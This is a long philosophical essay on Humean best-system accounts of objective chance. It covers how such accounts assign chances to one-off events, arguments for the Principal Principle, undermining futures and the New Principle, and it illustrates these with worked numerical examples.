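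Lewis saw that letting a system use any predicate would ruin the account. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. The sentence "everything is F" is true, very short, and as strong as a true sentence can be, because it excludes every world except ours. If it were the best system, every true generalisation would follow from it and so count as a law, including the one about spheres of gold. There would be no chances between 0 and 1, since the sentence entails how every coin lands.

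Lewis's solution is to use a fixed vocabulary of fundamental properties, which he called perfectly natural and took to mark the real similarities among things. This removes F, but it also makes a special clause for a historical event far too long to be worth including. Backmann and Reutlinger explain in *Better Best Systems* that even entropy would need a long list of all the microscopic arrangements that can realise it. A definition of "war" or "government" in terms of particles would be at least as long, and the clause would save at most 1 bit.

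In *Laws and Natural Properties*, Loewer (2007) thinks that Lewis's solution separates the laws from the aims of physics. Building on an argument of van Fraassen's, he imagines that physicists find a final theory that meets all their standards better than any rival could. Its basic terms might not refer to perfectly natural properties. If we translated it into Lewis's vocabulary, it might become so clumsy that another theory beat it, and Lewis would have to say that the other theory gives the laws. Physicists could then know every particular fact about the world and have the best theory by their own standards, but still be wrong about the laws.

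Loewer rejects "everything is F" for a different reason, which is that it explains nothing and nobody can extract information from it about what interests scientists. He proposes that theories should compete together with the languages they are written in. The winning pair determines both the laws and the properties that matter to science, so he calls this the Package Deal Account. On his account, we judge each theory by how much it explains about truths of scientific interest, as stated in present-day scientific English or in whatever improved language succeeds it. Loewer admits the proposal is vague. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that Humeans can deal with F without relying on natural properties or on separate systems for different vocabularies.

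Scientific English already has words such as "war" and "inflation", so on Loewer's account a clause about unification would be short enough to write down, though still much longer than 1 bit. A freer vocabulary matters more for by-products, because it allows general rules about wars or firms, and these may cover a one-off event.

### Separate systems for history and economics

Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, go further and give up on a single best system. They argue that simplicity, strength and their balance all depend on a choice of basic terms, so we can't compare systems that use different terms. Instead, we can choose a set of terms, such as those of ecology, and find the best system for that set. A true generalisation is a law relative to a set of terms if it appears in all the best systems that use them. "Everything is F" may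 be a law relative to F, but nobody is interested in that choice of terms.

This better best system account is the most promising one for anyone who wants chances for wars or new technologies without deriving them from physics. Suppose a system for history has only 64 basic terms, such as "state", "border" and "war", so that each takes 6 bits to write. A rule about the probability of war between neighbouring states might then take only 30 bits. If the frequency of war in such cases were 0.1, the rule would save as many bits as it takes to write after 57 cases, compared with 940 for the 500-bit clause. But a special clause for one event would still take more bits than it saved, since using even one of the 64 terms takes 6 bits.

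A war without precedent could therefore have a chance in the historical system, but only as one of many wars, and the same goes for a new technology. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new types of aircraft succeed commercially, compared with a fifth of large government-funded projects. The first supersonic airliner belongs to both groups. If the system has a rule for only one group, that rule gives the airliner its chance. If it has rules for both, it also needs a way to combine them, which may require more cases than history contains. Since our interests determine the basic terms, they also influence which rule the system has.

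History and economics may have no laws. Backmann and Reutlinger object that most economic generalisations have exceptions. Demand for a product can rise without raising its price, for example if the government intervenes. Economists therefore add "other things being equal", but if this means only "unless something interferes", the generalisation can never be false and has no content. Schrenk's *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws* (2014) defends best systems whose laws tolerate exceptions. In one version of his view, which Backmann and Reutlinger discuss, the law lists each exception by name, as in "all tigers except Bino the albino have orange and black stripes". Such a list could include a one-off event, but it would only record that the event happened, without assigning it a chance.

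Roberts, who is sceptical that the social sciences have laws, points out in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* that the absence of such laws would not make history undetermined, because the laws of microphysics might still fix everything people do. Similarly, the Mentaculus might still assign a chance to a war that no system of social science covers.

Callender and Cohen doubt that the physical chances would match those of other sciences. Physicists spread probability over the positions and momenta of particles, whereas ecologists use variables such as the number of one-year-old females. The same series of events can be typical when sorted one way and very unusual when sorted another. A series of coin tosses might contain an ordinary mixture of heads and tails even though women made almost all the tosses. Callender and Cohen conclude that we have no reason to expect the physical distribution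 to make every successful generalisation likely, from the growth of animal populations to the fact that people keep pillows on beds.

This doesn't refute Albert and Loewer, since the sciences may still agree even though no one has proved that they do. But it leaves a gap in the case for a single chance, and that gap is hardest to close for one-off events. If physics and economics gave a repeated event chances of 0.1 and 0.4, its frequency over thousands of cases would show that at least one of them was badly wrong. A one-off event has no such frequency. On the better best system account, it would have one chance relative to physics and another relative to economics, with no common standard for choosing between them.

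### When two systems are nearly tied

Two systems can also disagree about a one-off event when they share a vocabulary. Suppose that thousands of patients take between 1 and 10 units of a drug, which sometimes makes them ill, and that only one person in history ever takes 200 units. One system gives the chance of illness at dose *d* as 1 − 0.99^*d*, and another gives it as *d*/(*d* + 99). The systems are otherwise identical, and both give a coin toss a 1/2 chance of landing heads. The two formulas are about equally simple, and they nearly agree about all the ordinary doses:

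| Dose (units) | Chance from 1 − 0.99^*d* | Chance from *d*/(*d* + 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.866 | 0.669 |

With a few thousand patients, the two systems would typically differ in fit by only about one bit. They are practically tied, yet they assign considerably different chances to the outcome of the one large dose.

The consequences of a tie depend on how Humeans treat it, and Loew and Jaag compare three proposals in *What Humeans should say about tied best systems*. In his early work, Lewis counted a regularity as a law if it belonged to every tied system. On that view, coins keep their chance of 1/2, and the large dose has no exact chance of causing illness. By 1994, Lewis held that there are no laws unless one system is best. He worried that if the tied systems had little in common, his earlier view would leave hardly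 any laws. Ned Hall instead proposes that a tie makes it indeterminate what the laws are. Loewer also accepts that the laws may be partly indeterminate, though he finds it plausible that our world is rich enough for all reasonable standards to agree.

Lewis's later view seems too drastic. If chance is well defined only when one system is clearly ahead, then a disagreement between systems about one patient would mean that no coin in history had a well-defined chance of landing heads. Humeans would do better to keep whatever the leading systems have in common. These systems assign the same chances to coins and ordinary doses, and they also give the large dose a better than even chance of causing illness. A Humean who accepts unsharp chances could say that the chance is the range from 0.67 to 0.87. Linnemann and Michels reject the demand for a single best theory more generally, because they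 think it oversimplifies how trade-offs work.

Hall imagines two theories, Safe and Sorry, that tie for best system because they do equally well on everything that ever happens. They disagree about one possible particle collider experiment, which would go smoothly according to Safe but set off a second Big Bang according to Sorry. The scientists decide not to run it. Nothing in the mosaic then favours either theory, so a Humean has to say that there is no definite fact about what the experiment would have done. The scientists were still right to be careful because, as Loew and Jaag point out, nobody knows the entire mosaic. For all the scientists knew, some distant event made Sorry the one best system.

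Hall also considers a version in which the experiment is harmless on both theories. He objects that Humean scientists who knew about the tie would have no reason to run it, because they would already know everything there was to know about the laws. Loew and Jaag reply that running it would break the tie, and that the resulting laws would explain more. If they are right, a single event can sometimes decide which system is best, because the very small amount it adds to a system's score is enough to break a tie.

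The same could happen with the drug. The first formula gains about 0.4 bits on the second if the patient who takes 200 units falls ill, and loses about 1.3 bits to it if the patient stays well. If the formulas were otherwise exactly tied, the outcome would therefore settle which one gave the true chances, including this patient's chance of falling ill. Ismael (2023), in *Humean Disillusion*, explains that a chance can't guide our expectations about an event if the correct theory of chance depends too sensitively on that event. The problem does not arise for coins, because a single toss makes no appreciable difference to the theory. Lewis's demand for a clear lead has an advantage here, even if he applied it too widely, because a lead of 1 bit is not clear and so the patient's illness could not settle what its own chance had been.

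## Why a chance should guide belief about a single event

If the Mentaculus is the best system and assigns a chance of 0.12 to the world's countries uniting, the Principal Principle requires anyone who knows this, and has no better information, to believe to degree 0.12 that they will unite. The Principle doesn't explain why a summary of the whole of history should guide belief about one event. Hoefer, Schwarz and Loewer have each tried to derive it from something more basic.

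### Hoefer's argument from medium-length runs

Hoefer begins with a setup that occurs very often, such as a coin toss, and an outcome with chance *x*. On his account, the outcome's frequency over all of history must be close to *x* and stable across times and places, and the results must look random. Otherwise the best system would contain a different rule for this setup, or none.

Suppose someone has to predict what proportion of the next *n* trials will have this outcome, where *n* is fairly large but much smaller than the total number of trials in history. In most runs of this length, the proportion will be close to *x* and will vary around it with no pattern that anyone could exploit. Predicting the exact proportion in each run would be even better, but that would require knowing the future. Over a decent number of runs, any fixed prediction clearly different from *x* will almost always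 have a larger average error than predicting *x* each time.

If the chance is 0.3, for example, someone who relies on it will expect 15 occurrences in a run of 50. Someone who uses 0.4 will expect 20, and will be closer only if at least 18 occur. In a typical random-looking series, that happens in about 22% of runs of 50 and about 5% of runs of 200. Hoefer accepts that a person with the wrong number may get lucky, and claims only that the right number does better most of the time.

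He avoids saying that the right number will "probably" do better, because "probably" would refer to a second chance, and we would need the Principle to justify letting that chance affect our expectations. He thinks hypothetical frequentists can't avoid this circle, because they define chance by an endless imaginary series, which implies nothing about the runs people actually encounter.

### From the run to a single trial

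Hoefer argues that the Principle applies even to people who bet on one roll of the dice and then stop. Having a credence of 0.3 in an outcome throughout a run of 50 trials means having that credence on each trial. If that credence were unreasonable on each trial, it could not be reasonable for the whole run.

A simple scoring rule, which is not part of Hoefer's argument, shows what this step achieves. Suppose that the penalty on each trial is the square of the gap between a person's credence and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the outcome has frequency *f* and the person always has credence *q*, the average penalty is

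*f*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *f*)*q*² = *f*(1 − *f*) + (*q* − *f*)².

The average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *f*. With a frequency of 0.3, it is 0.21 for a credence of 0.3, 0.22 for a credence of 0.4, and 0.30 for a credence of 0. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties on the separate trials, as Hoefer's argument requires.

On any particular trial, however, the credence with the lowest penalty is 0 or 1. A credence of 0.3 is the best policy only for someone who can't tell the trials apart. Hoefer considers a person whose coins tend to turn over an even number of times, so that they usually land the same way up as they started. Someone who knows this and sees the coin start heads up should have a credence in heads above 0.5, but someone who doesn't know it can reasonably stay at 0.5. Ismael sets a similar condition in *On Chance (or, Why I am Only a Half-Humean)*, using the BRCA2 gene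 as an example. If 45% of carriers develop cancer, the probability for one carrier is 0.45 only if the carrier was picked at random and we know nothing else that might affect the probability.

If an event belongs to no run, *f* can only be 0 or 1, and the policy with the lowest penalty is to be certain of whatever actually happens. Hoefer's argument then lacks its first premise, because there are no medium-length runs of world unifications in which a credence of 0.12 does better than one of 0.3. This isn't a problem for Hoefer, who thinks that an event outside every pattern has no chance, but it is for Lewis, Albert and Loewer, who allow such events to have chances.

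Some one-off events belong to a run indirectly. The engineer's device fires when its three radioactive atoms have all decayed. History contains a vast number of groups of three atoms of the same isotope, and in about one eighth of these groups all three atoms decay within a given hour. We can therefore apply Hoefer's argument to the groups, and through them to the firing of the device.

The single spin of the 234-slot roulette wheel belongs to a long run of spins on wheels of many sizes. Over that run, someone who gives each slot on an *N*-slot wheel a credence of 1/*N* will do better than someone who always gives 00 a credence of 2/*N*. Suppose a third person uses 1/*N* for every wheel except the 234-slot one, where they give 00 a credence of 1/10. Their policy differs from the first person's on only one spin, so no long run can show that the exception is a mistake. The reason to reject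 the exception is inductive, because we know of no difference between this wheel and the others that would justify it. Ismael thinks that every chance involves an inductive bet of this kind, because it extends a recorded pattern to new cases, and concludes that chances can't be mere patterns. Later tosses of a coin can show whether the bet was a good one, but the 234-slot wheel is spun only once.

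### A wheel with an unlucky record

Hoefer's 43-slot wheel, on which 00 comes up 32 times in 800 spins, lies between these extremes. His argument might seem to favour a credence in 00 equal to its frequency, 1/25, rather than its chance, 1/43. He replies that 800 spins are too few to guarantee that the frequency is stable over shorter runs.

We can divide the 800 spins into 16 blocks of 50. Someone who uses 1/25 expects two zeros in each block, and someone who uses 1/43 expects about 1.2. Hoefer imagines that 12 of the 32 zeros come in the last 90 spins. Suppose that six fall in each of the last two blocks, and that of the other 14 blocks, nine contain one zero, four contain two and one contains three. The chance, 1/43, is then the better guide in nine of the 16 blocks, even though it is well below the overall frequency of 1/25.

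Hoefer concedes that this is a weaker defence than he can give for coins. If we drew sets of 50 spins at random from the 800, 1/25 would do better more often than 1/43, and over all 800 spins it is exactly right. He thinks using 1/43 instead does limited harm. The squared penalties support this view, totalling about 30.7 for 1/25 and 30.9 for 1/43. The financial loss could be more noticeable. A gambler who trusted the chance of 1/43 would happily let others bet on 00 at odds of 30 to 1. He would win one unit on each of 768 spins, lose 30 on each of the other 32, and finish 192 units down.

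The gambler can fairly say that he could not have known about the bad luck in advance, and that the same method would have worked on most other wheels. Someone who relied on a chance of 0.12 for unification could make the first excuse but not the second, unless the same method had worked for other events.

### Schwarz and the counting of histories

Loewer considers a simpler argument that starts from a known frequency. Suppose we know that an outcome occurs in exactly 30 of 100 trials, and we know of no relevant difference between the trials. It seems we should have the same credence in the outcome on each trial. If that credence were 0.4, we would be willing to pay 40 pence on every trial for a ticket worth a pound if the outcome occurred. We would then spend £40 and get back £30, whatever the order of the results. Loewer thinks the argument has some force, but he distrusts its first step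 because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule about treating possibilities equally that he and Albert reject as a basis for the uniform distribution.

Schwarz is more willing to start from equal credences. In the world of ten events, suppose someone knows only that the even theory, which gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, is the best system. For a Humean, this is information about what happens. The history presumably contains five 0s and five 1s in a random-looking order. There are 252 sequences with five of each, and 126 of them have a 1 in any given place. If she divides her credence equally among the sequences, her credence in a 1 at that place is 1/2, as the Principle requires. Excluding orderly sequences such as 0101010101 doesn't change the result, because swapping the 0s and 1s in an orderly sequence gives another that is equally orderly.

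The same method gives approximately the right credence for a combination of events. Of the 252 sequences, 21 have a 1 in each of three chosen places, so the credence is 1/12, compared with a chance of 1/8. With 1,000 events, half of them 1s, the credence is 0.1246, almost exactly 1/8. A history with many decays would therefore justify a credence very close to 1/8 that the engineer's device will fire.

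Counting histories doesn't work as well when the chance of a one-off event comes from extending a formula. Suppose the first of the two drug formulas, 1 − 0.99^*d*, is clearly better whatever happens to the patient who takes 200 units. It gives that patient a 0.87 chance of falling ill. The formula belongs to the best system of two histories that differ only in whether the patient falls ill, so knowing that it is the best doesn't help us choose between them. If we give the two histories equal credence, our credence that the patient will fall ill is 0.5. To reach 0.87, we would have to favour the history in which the patient falls ill by about 6.5 to 1 from the outset.

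Schwarz discusses a related difficulty in *Are recalcitrant worlds less probable?* He imagines coins that land heads more often the heavier they are. A simple linear formula may best summarise their results even if the actual frequencies deviate from it somewhat, because a better-fitting formula would be too complicated. He calls worlds with such deviations recalcitrant. The Principle requires us to give a recalcitrant world less credence than one that follows the formula closely, in exactly the ratio of the probabilities the formula assigns to them. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to favour more regular worlds, but admits that justifying the exact ratio would take much more work.

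He therefore prefers to say that chances apply only to local events, not to whole histories, and that the Principle holds approximately for those events. This may well save his derivation for coins, but it doesn't obviously help with the patient who takes 200 units, because one person's illness is already a local event.

Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, object that Schwarz's equal credences are hard to define for infinite histories, because we may need to know the chances to choose the right way of spreading credence evenly. They start instead from exchangeable credences, which don't depend on the order of results, so that heads-heads-tails is as credible as heads-tails-heads. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable credences about an endless series of tosses believes exactly what she would believe about a coin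 with a fixed but unknown bias. Barrett and Chen add a law that the series must be random, with a long-run frequency of heads of 1/2. This rules out every other bias, so her credence in heads on each toss must be 1/2.

They regard exchangeability as a precise version of an ordinary inductive assumption, such as the assumption that electrons behave the same way on Monday as on Friday. Their result holds approximately for long finite series, with an error that shrinks as the series grows. But a single event has no order to rearrange, so exchangeability doesn't constrain our credence in it.

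### Loewer and the best source of advice

Loewer's own argument, in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, doesn't need a series. Fit measures how much information a theory's probabilities provide about what happens. But a probability of 0.9 is informative only to someone who is willing to let it affect her degree of belief. So when we judge theories by their fit, we already assume that people will use the probabilities as the Principle requires.

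Loewer imagines someone who, instead of matching her credence in a proposition to its probability, sets it at 1 minus that probability. If a theory gives rain a probability of 0.1, she believes to degree 0.9 that it will rain. She will find theories more informative the lower the probabilities they assign to truths, so her best theory will assign 0.1 where ours assigns 0.9. She will therefore end up with the same credences as we do, though our rule is simpler. Loewer does consider it irrational to accept that a theory is the best source of advice about what to believe and then believe something else.

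This argument covers unification, because the Mentaculus gives it a probability too. Its weak point is that the best source overall may not be the best on every subject, just as the best doctor in a country might be unreliable about one rare disease. The Mentaculus would be the best system because of how well it summarises an enormous number of other events, and it could remain the best even if it were badly wrong about unification.

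Loewer could reply that we have to form some opinion about unification and that nobody knows of a better basis for one than the chance. If so, a credence of 0.12 is reasonable, though this doesn't show that adopting it will lead to success. Loewer doesn't claim that it does, and he doubts that anyone can show, without assuming the Principle, that following it leads to success.

### The doubts of Strevens and Hall

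According to Hoefer, Strevens (1999) denies in *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World* that any theory of chance can justify the Principle. Strevens nevertheless proves a result close to the one Hoefer wants. In his betting game, Nature sets the odds and the player chooses which side to take. A player who follows the chances wins over a medium-length run if the actual frequency is closer to the chance than Nature's odds are. Strevens does not think this justifies the Principle, because nothing guarantees that the frequency will be close enough.

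Hoefer replies that Humean chances are guaranteed to be close to the frequencies in most runs, since the best system would have contained a different chance if the frequencies had been very different. Strevens considers building this closeness into the definition of chance, but objects that it would then be harder to show that chances exist. Hoefer argues that this objection applies to theories that define chance as a limiting frequency, not to best-system accounts.

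Hoefer's answer is convincing for coins. But suppose that a one-off event has a chance of 0.12 and that Nature's odds correspond to a probability of 0.5. Strevens's condition is met only if the event doesn't happen, because 0 is closer to 0.12 than 0.5 is, and 1 is farther away. So no definition of chance can guarantee the condition here without also guaranteeing the outcome.

Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, points out that Hoefer's guarantee is limited even for coins, because it helps only people who have the right value for the chance, and they have to estimate that value from the small part of history they have seen. Khawaja concludes that Humeans should settle for saying that the Principle has a high objective chance of leading to accurate beliefs, which believers in propensities can say too. Hoefer accepts that our estimates can be wrong,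 but thinks this is only the ordinary problem of induction, which affects all our knowledge.

Ned Hall's *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004) denies that Humeans have any advantage here. Lewis had challenged believers in propensities to show that knowledge of a propensity could constrain rational belief before they called it a chance. Hall replies that constraining belief is simply part of the concept of chance, so someone who treats chances as a basic feature of reality has nothing further to prove. Hoefer objects that Hall asserts this without arguing for it. If a quantity can take any value no matter what actually happens, calling it "chance" gives nobody a reason to let it guide their beliefs.

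Hall also suggests that the Principle might follow from more general constraints on belief, such as exchangeability. Hoefer dismisses this because he thinks such constraints just restate the Principle. Barrett and Chen's proof suggests that he dismisses it too quickly, since they defend exchangeability as part of ordinary inductive reasoning. They also claim that both Humeans and their opponents can use their derivation, as long as the laws guarantee the right frequency. Traditional propensities don't guarantee this, so Humeans keep some advantage for events that happen often. But Humeans have not shown that their chances are any better as a guide to an event that belongs to no series.

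### When physics and the record disagree

Even if chance should guide belief, a single event can have two different chances. Hoefer imagines a demon who knows the complete physical state of the area around a railway at six each morning and uses the microphysical chances to calculate how likely the 09:37 train is to be late. The answer is usually about 0.3, but over all of history the train is late on only 15% of mornings. One morning the demon tells a passenger that the chance is 0.3, and God tells the passenger that it is 0.15, based on the record. The two numbers are compatible, because one is the chance given the physical state of the world that morning and the other is the chance for the 09:37 in general, but the passenger can have only one credence about whether the train will be late.

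Many philosophers would tell her to use 0.3, because it uses more information. Hoefer thinks that 0.15 may be the better guide. The microphysical chances are in the best system because they summarise microscopic events well. A late train is a complicated combination of such events in a tiny part of the mosaic, and nothing guarantees that the calculated chances will match the frequency of late trains. Hoefer thinks that people who assume they must match are treating chances as forces that bring events about. His argument for the Principle favours whichever number does better over runs of mornings. Over 1,000 mornings, the squared penalties total 127.5 for someone who uses 0.15 and 150 for someone who uses 0.3.

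A defender of the Mentaculus could reply that such a disagreement is extremely unlikely. If the chance of lateness is 0.3 and the mornings are roughly independent, the probability that the train will be late on 15% or fewer of 1,000 mornings is less than 1 in 10^26. A physicist would conclude that either the calculation or the theory was wrong, much as Albert does when physics and economics disagree. But Hoefer only needs the disagreement to be possible. On the description-length measure, the misfit adds about 88 bits over 1,000 mornings. Defining the 09:37 in terms of particles would take far more bits, so the physical theory could remain the best system without any correction for trains.

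The defender's better reply is that God has told the passenger something about the future. The frequency over all of history includes mornings that haven't happened yet, so it is inadmissible relative to the demon's chance, as a look into a crystal ball would be. Conditional on the train being late on 15% of all mornings, the Mentaculus's chance of lateness would normally be close to 0.15. The defender can therefore agree that the passenger's credence should be 0.15, while maintaining that the chance was 0.3.

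This removes much, but not all, of the practical disagreement. Suppose the passenger has no help from God and knows only that the train has been late on 15% of several thousand mornings. Lewis counts past records as admissible, so he would tell her to use the demon's 0.3 for tomorrow. Hoefer's advice seems better, because a Humean theory can be the best summary of the world and still predict trains poorly, and the record of several thousand mornings is strong evidence that this theory does.

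### When there is no record

We can't check the 0.12 chance of unification against a record of past unifications. That leaves the number derived from physics as the only candidate for guiding belief, but it doesn't make the number more reliable. If the Mentaculus were wrong about unification, we might never find out, whereas we would find an error about trains by checking the record.

A defender might instead form a run by grouping events that have about the same chance. We test weather forecasters this way when we check whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announced a 30% probability. Suppose the Mentaculus gives a chance of about 0.12 to each of 1,000 unrelated events, including elections, storms and the unification of the world's countries, and 120 of them happen. Someone with a credence of 0.12 in each would have done better than someone who used any clearly different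 fixed value. Hoefer's argument would then apply to the group, which includes unification.

However, the example of the train shows that the best system might not have such a good record with large-scale events. Even if its overall record were that good, it could still do badly with unprecedented ones. Perhaps 990 of the 1,000 events are of familiar kinds and 115 of those happen, while five of the ten unprecedented events happen. The overall frequency is still 12%, but someone who used 0.12 for the unprecedented events would have been seriously misled.

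A person who learned that the chance was 0.12, and knew nothing else relevant, could still reasonably adopt a credence of 0.12. She would be assuming, by induction, that a theory that succeeds where we can test it will do about as well where we can't. Hoefer would tell her to rely on her other evidence instead, and in practice she would have to do that anyway, because nobody can calculate the chance.

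## Futures that would have changed the chances

On a best-system account, the chances depend on everything that ever happens, including future events. Anyone who learned that unification has a chance of 0.12 would therefore also learn something about the rest of history. Some possible futures, which philosophers call undermining futures, would have made today's chances different. Because of them, Lewis believed for more than a decade that his account of chance contradicted the Principal Principle.

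### Lewis's tritium atoms

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a half-life of 12.32 years, so each atom has about a 5.5% chance of decaying in its first year. Lewis imagined a future in which many more tritium atoms come into existence than have existed so far, and all of them decay much sooner than usual. As Dohrn (2021) explains in *Chance Debugged*, a Humean can't say the past prevents this, because Humeans deny that past events force later ones to follow the same pattern. If the decays are independent, the chance that 1,000 new atoms all decay within a year is about 1 in 10^1262. The chance gets smaller as the number of atoms grows, but it is never 0.

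If that future came about, most of the tritium atoms in history would have lasted less than a year, and the best summary of their decays would contain a much shorter half-life. On Lewis's view, the half-life would then have been short all along, including today, rather than having changed. So today's chances give a tiny probability to a future in which they would have been different.

### Deriving the contradiction

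Let H be history up to now, T the true theory of chance and F the future in which the new tritium atoms all decay within a year. The argument then runs as follows:

1. H and T together imply that F has a present chance, *x*, which is greater than 0.
2. H and T are both admissible, so by the Principal Principle, Cr(F | H and T) = *x*.
3. By the best-system analysis, if H and F are both true, the best theory has a shorter half-life and T is false. So H, T and F can't all be true.
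4. A rational person gives no credence to what can't be true, so Cr(F | H and T) = 0.
5. Lines 2 and 4 require the same credence to be both greater than 0 and equal to 0.

Schwarz gives a smaller example with his world of ten events. The even theory gives ten 1s in a row a chance of 1/1,024, the same as any other sequence. But if that sequence occurred, "the outcome is always 1" would be a better summary of the world. Anyone who is sure that the even theory is the best system can therefore rule the sequence out, although the Principle requires her to give it a credence of 1/1,024.

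Lewis called this problem the "big bad bug" in his metaphysics. An obvious way to avoid it is to deny line 2 by saying that T is inadmissible. T does give information about the future, since it implies that F won't happen, and Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, likens it to a crystal ball. But people need some information about the chances to apply the Principle, so they could never apply it if all such information were inadmissible.

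### Whether anything with a chance could happen

A related objection, which doesn't involve belief, is that if an outcome has some chance of happening, it seems that it could happen while having that chance. In 1993, John Bigelow, John Collins and Robert Pargetter turned this thought into the Basic Chance Principle. As Bhogal and Hicks state it in *What Chance Doesn't Know*, the principle says that if a proposition has a chance above 0 at some time, then there is a possible world where the proposition is true, history up to that time is the same as in the actual world, and the proposition has the same chance at that time. Jonathan Schaffer's slightly stronger Realization Principle adds that this world must have the same laws as ours.

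Bhogal and Hicks consider a world in which people toss coins ten million times and not much else happens. About half the tosses land heads, so the chance of heads is 0.5, and there is a minute but positive chance that every toss lands heads. On a best-system account, however, if every toss had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1 or very close to it. No possible world contains both the chance of 0.5 and the ten million heads. (The example assumes that the world has no dice or roulette wheels, because their results might keep the coin's chance at 0.5.)

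Critics can make the same point about Schwarz's world of 517 heads and 483 tails. If the chance of heads were 0.9, the chance of exactly 517 heads in 1,000 tosses would be less than 1 in 10^207. They object that a Humean who rules out 0.9 treats a very improbable result as impossible.

Schwarz says that Humeans usually accept that their account conflicts with this intuition, and that some allege the intuition comes from dubious "theological" sources. He adds that it might also come from an uncritical use of the Principal Principle. Humeans could also say that people who imagine the tosses tend to imagine them as part of a larger world. Bhogal and Hicks point out that even ten million heads can belong to a longer series in which the frequency approaches 0.5. A Humean can then agree that the chance was 0.5 throughout, and must deny it only if there were no other tosses. This is still a problem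 for the account, but a smaller one than it first appears, because we form our judgements about coins in a world that contains much more than one run of tosses.

Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, argues that a theory of this general kind can satisfy the Basic Chance Principle if it gives up the assumption that there is only one history. On Everett's many-worlds version of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs on some branch of reality, and the chances are the weights of the branches. Later events on a branch do not change the weights at an earlier branching point, so no future can undermine them. Some branches contain extremely long runs of one result, and their inhabitants misjudge the chance. However, this solution replaces Lewis's single mosaic with a vast collection of histories.

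### The New Principle

In 1994, Ned Hall, Michael Thau and Lewis proposed changing the rule about belief and leaving the account of chance alone. The New Principle, in a form due to Hall, is

Cr(A | T and E) = Ch(A | T and E).

T is again the proposition specifying which theory of chance is true, and E can be any other evidence, admissible or not. Under the old Principle, people who know the chances should match their credence in A to its chance, whereas under the New Principle they should match it to the chance of A given T. If T rules out F, the chance of F given T is 0, so their credence in F should also be 0. This removes the contradiction, because the Principle no longer requires a positive credence in F.

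Bhogal and Hicks compare this to using a medical hotline. The caller describes a rash and adopts the adviser's opinion about people with that rash, not about people in general. Similarly, someone who knows T should ask how likely A is given T. Rachael Briggs suggests that an adviser of this kind can't have more evidence than the caller. Bhogal and Hicks reply that the adviser may know a great deal that the caller doesn't, as long as the caller has some relevant information to add.

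The old and new rules give different credences even in a very small world. Suppose history consists of ten coin tosses, and the chance of heads is 1/2 if and only if exactly five of them land heads. (A real best system would allow more variation in the number of heads but fewer orderly sequences.) The chance that the first two tosses land heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But anyone who knows that the chance of heads is 1/2 also knows that there are exactly five heads. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 252 have five heads, and 56 of those begin with two heads. Under the New Principle, the credence should therefore be 56/252 = 2/9, or about 0.222, rather than 1/4.

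The credence is lower than the chance because each head uses up one of the five. It is like drawing two cards from a pack of five red and five black cards without putting the first one back. The probability that both are red is 5/10 × 4/9, which is also 2/9. For a single toss, the credence and the chance are both 1/2.

The gap between credence and chance shrinks in a longer history. With 1,000 tosses, exactly 500 of them heads, the recommended credence in two heads at the start is 500/1,000 × 499/999, or about 0.24975. A more tolerant rule also narrows the gap. If the chance in the ten-toss world were 1/2 whenever four, five or six tosses landed heads, the credence would be 154/672, or about 0.229. In general, the credence given T can't differ from the chance by more than the chance that T is false. For tritium, that bound is far too small to matter.

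The difference can still be large near the end of a short history. Suppose nine of the ten tosses are done and five have landed heads. The chance of heads on the last toss is still 1/2. But someone who knows both the results so far and that the chance is 1/2 can work out that the last toss will land tails, so the New Principle gives heads a credence of 0.

Hall thinks the New Principle is better than the old one even for people who reject Humeanism. Lewis adopted the New Principle with some regret. He still thought the old Principle captured the ordinary concept of chance, so he admitted that nothing in a Humean world fits that concept perfectly, but he decided that Humean chances come close enough to deserve the name.

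Humean supervenience is compatible with the New Principle, and Levinstein and Spencer call this familiar good news for Humeans. But Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that the bug survives because Lewis misdiagnosed the source of the trouble with undermining. *The Principal Principle and Theories of Chance* objects that the New Principle seems to require a chance for the theory of chance itself, a worry Bhogal and Hicks share. Quantum mechanics, for example, gives probabilities for the decay of atoms but doesn't seem to give any for the claim that quantum mechanics is false.

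Bhogal and Hicks therefore keep the New Principle but deny that the chance of F given T is 0. In their view, philosophical theories about what makes claims about chance true have no bearing on what the chances are. They compare the fair coin that always lands heads to a single particle moving through an otherwise empty world under Newton's laws. Physicists take such a particle seriously, although a best-system account would give its world a much simpler law. Bhogal and Hicks call such worlds scientifically possible but metaphysically impossible. The proposal deals with both the Basic Chance Principle and the contradiction, but only for those willing to accept impossible worlds, and Bhogal and Hicks concede that many philosophers are not.

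### Attempts to keep the old Principle

For Hoefer, chances belong to the outcomes of chance setups, so he needn't accept that a vast future such as F has a chance. In a 1997 paper that Dohrn quotes, he proposed applying the Principal Principle only "to small parts of the overall pattern of events". Undermining then rarely arises, because a small part of the pattern is seldom enough to change the chances.

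The same paper describes a world about to end. There have been 30 events like coin tosses, 15 of them heads, and only ten are left. If between one and nine of these land heads, the chance of heads is 1/2. If none do, it is 1/3, and if all ten do, it is 2/3. Someone who knows that the chance is 1/2 can therefore rule out two of the 1,024 possible endings. By the New Principle, her credence that exactly five of the ten will land heads should be 252/1,022 instead of 252/1,024, a difference of about 0.0005.

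Now suppose that nine of the last ten events have been tails and only the final event is still to come. It is only one of 40, and its chance of heads is 1/2, but she can be certain that it will land heads. So it isn't enough to restrict the Principle to small parts of the pattern. Hoefer can reply that the other 39 results are inadmissible, because together with the chance they reveal how the last event turns out. That seems a good answer, but it means ordinary records of past results can become inadmissible as the end of a series approaches.

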